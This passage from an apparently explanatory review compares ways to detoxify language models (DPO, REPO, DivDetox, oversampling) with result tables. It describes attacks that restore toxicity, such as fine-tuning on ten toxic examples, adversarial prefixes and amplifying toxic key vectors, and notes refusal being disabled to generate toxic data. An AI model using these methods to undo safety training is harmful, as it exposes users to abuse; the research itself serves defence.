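| Original model | No subtraction | Toxic model trained on top 5% | Toxic model trained on top 2% |
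|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 38.9% | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-2 trained on least toxic 2% | 16.5% | 9.17% | 8.76% |
| GPT-2 trained on least toxic 5% | 11.2% | 6.09% | 5.75% |

Most of the reduction came from clean text, which lowered the rate from 38.9% to 11.2% without any toxic examples. The toxic model then roughly halved that rate. Park and Rudzicz report no measure of fluency, so some of the improvement may have made the text less fluent.

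The results give no clear reason to prefer the most extreme examples. The top 5% contains about 2.6 times as much text as the top 2%, with a lower average toxicity score (56% against 66%). The larger set worked better on the ordinary GPT-2 and slightly worse on the models with clean training, where the difference between 6.09% and 5.75% amounts to about four prompts. On the ordinary GPT-2, it also reduced attacks on people's identity from 11.6% to 8.6%, while the smaller set reduced them only to 10.8%. This may be because ranking by toxicity score puts the crudest text at the top and leaves out much of the hostility towards particular groups.

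### Preference pairs

Preference training changes the model itself, so nothing extra has to run when the model writes. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred continuation *y*⁺ and a rejected, toxic one *y*⁻. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that worked so well on the models trained with 4chan text, minimises

−log σ(*β* log [π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)] − *β* log [π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻)])

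where π is the probability that the model now gives to a continuation after the prompt, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, *β* controls how strongly the training responds to changes, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In words, training should make the preferred continuation more probable, relative to where it started, than the toxic one. If *β* is 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred continuation and halving that of the toxic one lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626. Halving both leaves it at 0.693.

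A model can lower its loss by learning any consistent difference between the toxic and preferred continuations. If every toxic continuation is about football and every preferred one is about gardening, it can simply learn to avoid football. This is the main argument for matched pairs, in which the two continuations differ in toxicity and as little else as possible.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 produced the preferred text by continuing each sentence normally, and the toxic text by continuing it while a toxicity probe pushed the model's activations towards toxicity. The researchers then trained a 24-layer version of GPT-2 on these pairs with DPO, and it stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity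 score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

They also examined how the training had worked. Each layer of the network contains 4,096 pairs of vectors. The first vector in a pair, the key, determines how strongly the current text activates the pair. The second, the value, is added to the model's activations in proportion to that strength, which makes some words more probable. The researchers found value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as their toxicity probe. One promoted obscenities, another sexual terms, and a third words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

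DPO had hardly changed any of these vectors. It had made tiny adjustments throughout the network that together shifted the activations, so prompts triggered the toxic value vectors less strongly. Lee and colleagues then multiplied just seven of the toxic keys by ten to make them respond more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it had started, and perplexity stayed the same. The training had taught the model to bypass its toxic mechanisms but had left them intact.

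If other models behave the same way, the choice of preference pairs determines which toxic mechanisms a model learns to bypass. Pairs full of obscenities may do little to help a model bypass the vector that promotes "delusional" and "hypocritical". This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues did not train on one kind of toxicity and test on another. The benefits of preference training for the 4chan models may also be easy to reverse.

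### Erasing the difference

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tried to make the change harder to undo. Their method, REPO, uses the same pairs. A small network called a discriminator takes the main model's activations at each token as input and predicts whether the token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. REPO trains the main model to make the discriminator fail. A second objective keeps the main model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's, so that it cannot defeat the discriminator by scrambling all its activations.

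The researchers compared REPO with DPO on GPT-2 and on Google's Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They measured average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts before and after three attacks. The first fine-tuned the detoxified model on ten toxic examples. The second searched for a prompt prefix that made the model's activations resemble those of the original model. The third calculated the average shift in activations caused by detoxification and removed it.

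| Stage | GPT-2: DPO | GPT-2: REPO | Gemma-2B: DPO | Gemma-2B: REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| Adversarial prefix | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| Removing the average shift | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

REPO's largest advantage was against the adversarial prefix on GPT-2, which barely affected the REPO model but made the DPO model more toxic than the original. The other differences were smaller. Removing the average shift in GPT-2 restored about as much toxicity with REPO as with DPO, and ten toxic examples partly undid both methods in both models. REPO makes detoxification more durable, but it does not remove the ability to write toxic text. The researchers have not tested it on larger models or on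 models that follow instructions.

A clear representation of toxicity could help REPO at the start, since the discriminator has to distinguish toxic from harmless text before the main model can learn to remove the difference. In the smallest GPT-2, a discriminator limited to a single direction lowered the toxicity score to 0.240, while one with an extra layer lowered it to 0.191, so toxicity evidently did not lie entirely along one direction. After successful training, however, the model should have less information about toxicity near its output, whereas Li and colleagues wanted the model to recognise toxicity clearly. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that general knowledge was unaffected, but they did not test whether the detoxified models could still recognise toxic text. A developer who needs a model both to moderate comments and to write politely should test for this.

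### Several toxic examples for each prompt

DPO compares each preferred answer with one toxic answer, but a prompt can lead to many kinds of toxic answer. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via the Diversity of Toxic Samples* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivDetox, which compares each preferred answer with seven toxic ones at once. The training used only 500 prompts, and the model being detoxified wrote all the answers.

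To get varied toxic answers, researchers gave the model separate instructions and examples for 11 categories of harm, including hate, violent crime, sexual content, self-harm and dangerous advice. They kept answers that Perspective API and Llama Guard 2 together rated as sufficiently toxic, and gave more weight in training to the most toxic answers and words. With one general instruction to write toxic text, the model Pythia-1.4B produced 2,233 hateful answers but only 240 about self-harm and 24 about weapons of mass destruction. With the separate instructions, it produced 2,988 hateful answers, 1,440 about self-harm and 421 about weapons of mass destruction. Hateful answers increased in number but fell from about 35% of the total to 21%.

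The researchers tested the detoxified models on sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and questions from Anthropic-HH, which includes requests for help with harmful activities. The next table shows the results for Pythia-1.4B. The Perspective columns show the average of each prompt's highest score, out of 100. The Llama Guard columns show the percentage of prompts with at least one unsafe answer. The last three rows show versions of DivDetox with one part changed.

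| Training | Openings: Perspective | Openings: Llama Guard | Questions: Perspective | Questions: Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 20.4 | 30.1 | 53.0 |
| DPO | 17.1 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 48.1 |
| DivDetox | 9.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 42.7 |
| One toxic answer per prompt | 15.3 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 45.0 |
| One general instruction | 9.9 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 45.2 |
| Toxic answers from another model | 12.4–13.9 | 7.1–8.3 | 7.6–9.6 | 43.7–47.2 |

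Using one toxic answer per prompt instead of seven made the results worse on every measure. This also reduced the number of toxic examples, apparently from 3,500 to 500, so the lower diversity may not be the only cause. A fairer comparison would keep seven answers per prompt but make them close paraphrases of each other.

The row for one general instruction better isolates the effect of category range, because the model still had seven toxic answers for each prompt. Narrower coverage made little difference for sentence openings (9.9 against 9.6) but a larger one for questions (9.7 against 6.1), which involve a wider range of harms. Variety seems to help most when the test includes kinds of harm that the narrower set covers poorly.

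Toxic answers from other models worked less well than the model's own, even when the other model was larger. Zhao and colleagues explain that models trained on different corpora tend to be toxic in different ways. Training on a model's own answers corrects things it is likely to write. But a model trained on heavily filtered text may be unable to write convincing examples of the rarer kinds of abuse. Coalson and colleagues had this problem when they tried to collect toxic text from the model they were studying.

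After DivDetox, the share of questions with answers that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe fell from 53.0% to 42.7%, while the Perspective score fell by four fifths. Perspective API mostly detects rude or abusive wording, whereas Llama Guard also flags polite help with a crime, so much of the remaining harm is probably in politely worded answers. GPT-4o, which rated individual answers to the questions, showed a larger improvement, from 47.6% unsafe to 8.7%. It was not used to select the training examples, so its ratings are a useful check on the other two.

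### Whether machines can write the toxic examples

Human-written abuse is slow and unpleasant to collect and label, so developers have an incentive to generate it. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) tested how well this works for rewriting toxic sentences politely, which is a different task from detoxifying a model that might write them.

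Researchers disabled the tendency of five language models to refuse requests, then asked them for toxic versions of harmless sentences. They trained a rewriting model on the resulting pairs and tested it on toxic sentences written by people. The joint score combines politeness, similarity in meaning and fluency.

| Writer of the toxic sentences | Source sentences | Distinct insults | Joint score |
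|---|---|---|---|
| People | ParaDetox, a collection of paired sentences | 390 | 0.481 |
| Language models | Neutral sentences from ParaDetox | 293–367 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Language models | Negative film reviews | 326–386 | 0.322–0.362 |

Machine-written examples gave worse results in every case, by 0.022 to 0.159. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the offensive wording. One model used a single form of a swear word 15,413 times, whereas the most frequent insult in the human data occurred 6,080 times.

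However, the number of distinct insults does not explain the results well. The set with the largest loss contained 353. Another set based on film reviews contained 386, almost as many as the human data, but scored only 0.338. The change of subject probably lowered the scores more, because the test sentences were not film reviews. Among the five sets that used ParaDetox sentences, there was almost no relationship between the number of insults and the score. The set with the fewest insults, 293, scored 0.451, better than the set with 342. How often each insult appears and how naturally it fits the sentence may matter more than the number of distinct insults.

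Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, took real toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian and had language models write polite versions. A rewriting model trained on 400 of the resulting pairs per language did better than one trained on 400 pairs written entirely by people, in all three languages where they could compare the two. In Spanish, the joint score was about 0.34 with the human-written pairs, just over 0.40 with the 400 SynthDetoxM pairs per language, and 0.47 with 4,000 per language. Language models seem to be better at removing toxicity from a sentence than at adding it convincingly. The study covered only explicit toxicity, though, so the result might not hold for hostile claims that contain no rude words.

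These findings are compatible with DivDetox's success with machine-written toxic answers. A rewriting model benefits from human examples because it has to handle whatever people write. For a model that generates text, its own output is the best sample of what it must learn to avoid writing. But its output on a few hundred prompts will not include everything that users might later provoke it to write, so a sensible dataset for a generator would probably combine the two sources. Zhao and colleagues did not compare human and machine-written toxic text with the same training method, so the best proportion of each is not yet known.

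### Which kinds of toxicity to include

A random sample of toxic web pages would produce a narrow dataset, since sexual pages in Common Crawl far outnumber hateful or violent ones. Setting a minimum number of examples for each kind of toxicity avoids this, and DivDetox's experimental results for questions support covering many kinds.

The case for setting a minimum number of examples for each target group is weaker. Examples about one group can help with another. The HSPD rewriting method, for instance, reduced but did not eliminate hostility towards disabled people without any training examples about them. Because hostility often depends on stereotypes or coded phrases specific to one group, it is reasonable to infer that a dataset should include each group separately, but none of the experiments here tested this by adding or removing groups.

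Implicit hostility needs separate attention because the usual ways of collecting examples tend to exclude it. Park and Rudzicz ranked documents by their Perspective scores, and Lee and colleagues generated toxic text with a probe trained on labelled comments. Both methods favour text that a simple classifier scores as clearly toxic. Explicit examples do have some effect on implicit hostility. In Coalson and colleagues' experiment, penalising influential tokens reduced both explicit and implicit hostility. How much implicit examples would add is unknown, because these studies did not compare otherwise similar datasets with and without them.

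When a preference pair uses an implicitly toxic example, the preferred response should make a different claim about the same group, for example by disputing the stereotype. If the preferred response were only a polite rewrite of the example, the model would learn to prefer a polite version of the same hateful claim.

### Harmless text about the same subjects

Liu and colleagues found higher perplexity without an expert, which is direct evidence for including harmless text from the same source as the toxic text. The need for harmless text about the same groups of people is an inference, though a strong one, because toxicity classifiers often mistake a group's name or dialect for abuse. Without harmless sentences about a group, a model can lower its loss by avoiding any mention of the group. Harmless examples should include ordinary news and conversation about the group, people's descriptions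 of abuse they have suffered, and text that quotes abuse to criticise it.

Careless labels can cancel out the benefit. Zhao and colleagues give examples of sentences that their automatic judges mislabelled, alongside a human annotator's verdict. In one, women watch a man who they say humiliated them by posting their pictures online and mocking their names. Perspective API rated it safe, while Llama Guard and the human annotator rated it unsafe. But the sentence reports abuse without endorsing it. Training a model to avoid such sentences would make it less useful to journalists and victims without reducing its capacity for abuse.

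Matching each toxic example with a harmless one on the same subject, similar in length and style, should give a model fewer irrelevant differences to learn. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues give this reason for using their synthetic pairs. But neither they nor Lee and colleagues compared matched pairs with unmatched ones, so the advantage is still an inference. Their pairs also share only an opening. The program always chose the most probable next word for the harmless continuation but pushed the toxic one away from the model's usual predictions. A discriminator might therefore learn to detect unusual text as well as toxic text. Pairing real toxic sentences with lightly edited, harmless versions would give closer matches, at least when the toxicity lies in the wording.

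### Repeating rare examples

A developer who finds only 50 examples of a rare kind of abuse can oversample them, which means repeating them in the training data. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, tested this on classifiers with eight collections of comments and tweets. Oversampling improved the results on seven of them, but the average F1 score rose only from 74.0 to 74.6, a gain no larger than the usual variation between training runs on several of the collections. Deleting harmless examples instead improved the results on only three.

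Repeating the rare examples until both classes were equally common led to overfitting, in which a classifier memorises particular sentences instead of learning what they have in common. Roughly halving the imbalance usually gave the best results. In one collection of tweets, harmless tweets outnumbered hateful ones 13.3 to 1. Repeating the hateful tweets until the ratio was 7.5 to 1 worked best, which meant each appeared a little less than twice on average.

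Varying the repeated examples can help more than copying them exactly. Zhang and colleagues replaced some abusive words with similar ones from a list of 3,331. On a collection of tweets where hate speech was the rarest class, at 6%, this raised the F1 score for hate speech from 40.5 to 44.1. Plain copies raised it to 43.6, and replacing words at random raised it to 41.8. Adding examples from other collections was less reliable, helping on only three of the six collections where the team tried it. The researchers suspect that the added texts came from sources too different from the original ones.

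It is unclear whether these results apply to language models that generate text. A generator trained on repeated examples might learn to avoid only the few insults it has memorised, much as a word list blocks only the words on it. It would be safer to repeat rare examples sparingly and to vary the prompts, wording and targets each time.

### Keeping some kinds for testing

A detoxified model can do well on the kinds of toxicity it trained on but badly on others. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found this when they tested circuit breakers, a method that changes a model's internal activations on harmful text. Circuit breakers lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.281 to 0.120 on prompts from Lee and colleagues' paired data, which they had used for training, while DPO lowered it to 0.144. On RealToxicityPrompts, which they had not used for training, circuit breakers lowered the score only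 from 0.513 to 0.332, while DPO lowered it to 0.224.

The experiment supports testing on text from a different source. A stricter test would also remove from the training data all examples of one kind of toxicity, such as threats, and all examples about one target group. Good results on both would suggest that the model had learned something general about toxicity. This stricter test is supported only by analogy with the tests on unfamiliar sources, since these studies did not systematically leave out one kind at a time. After the test, the developer can train the final model on all the examples, including those left out, but will then need new ones to measure how well it works.
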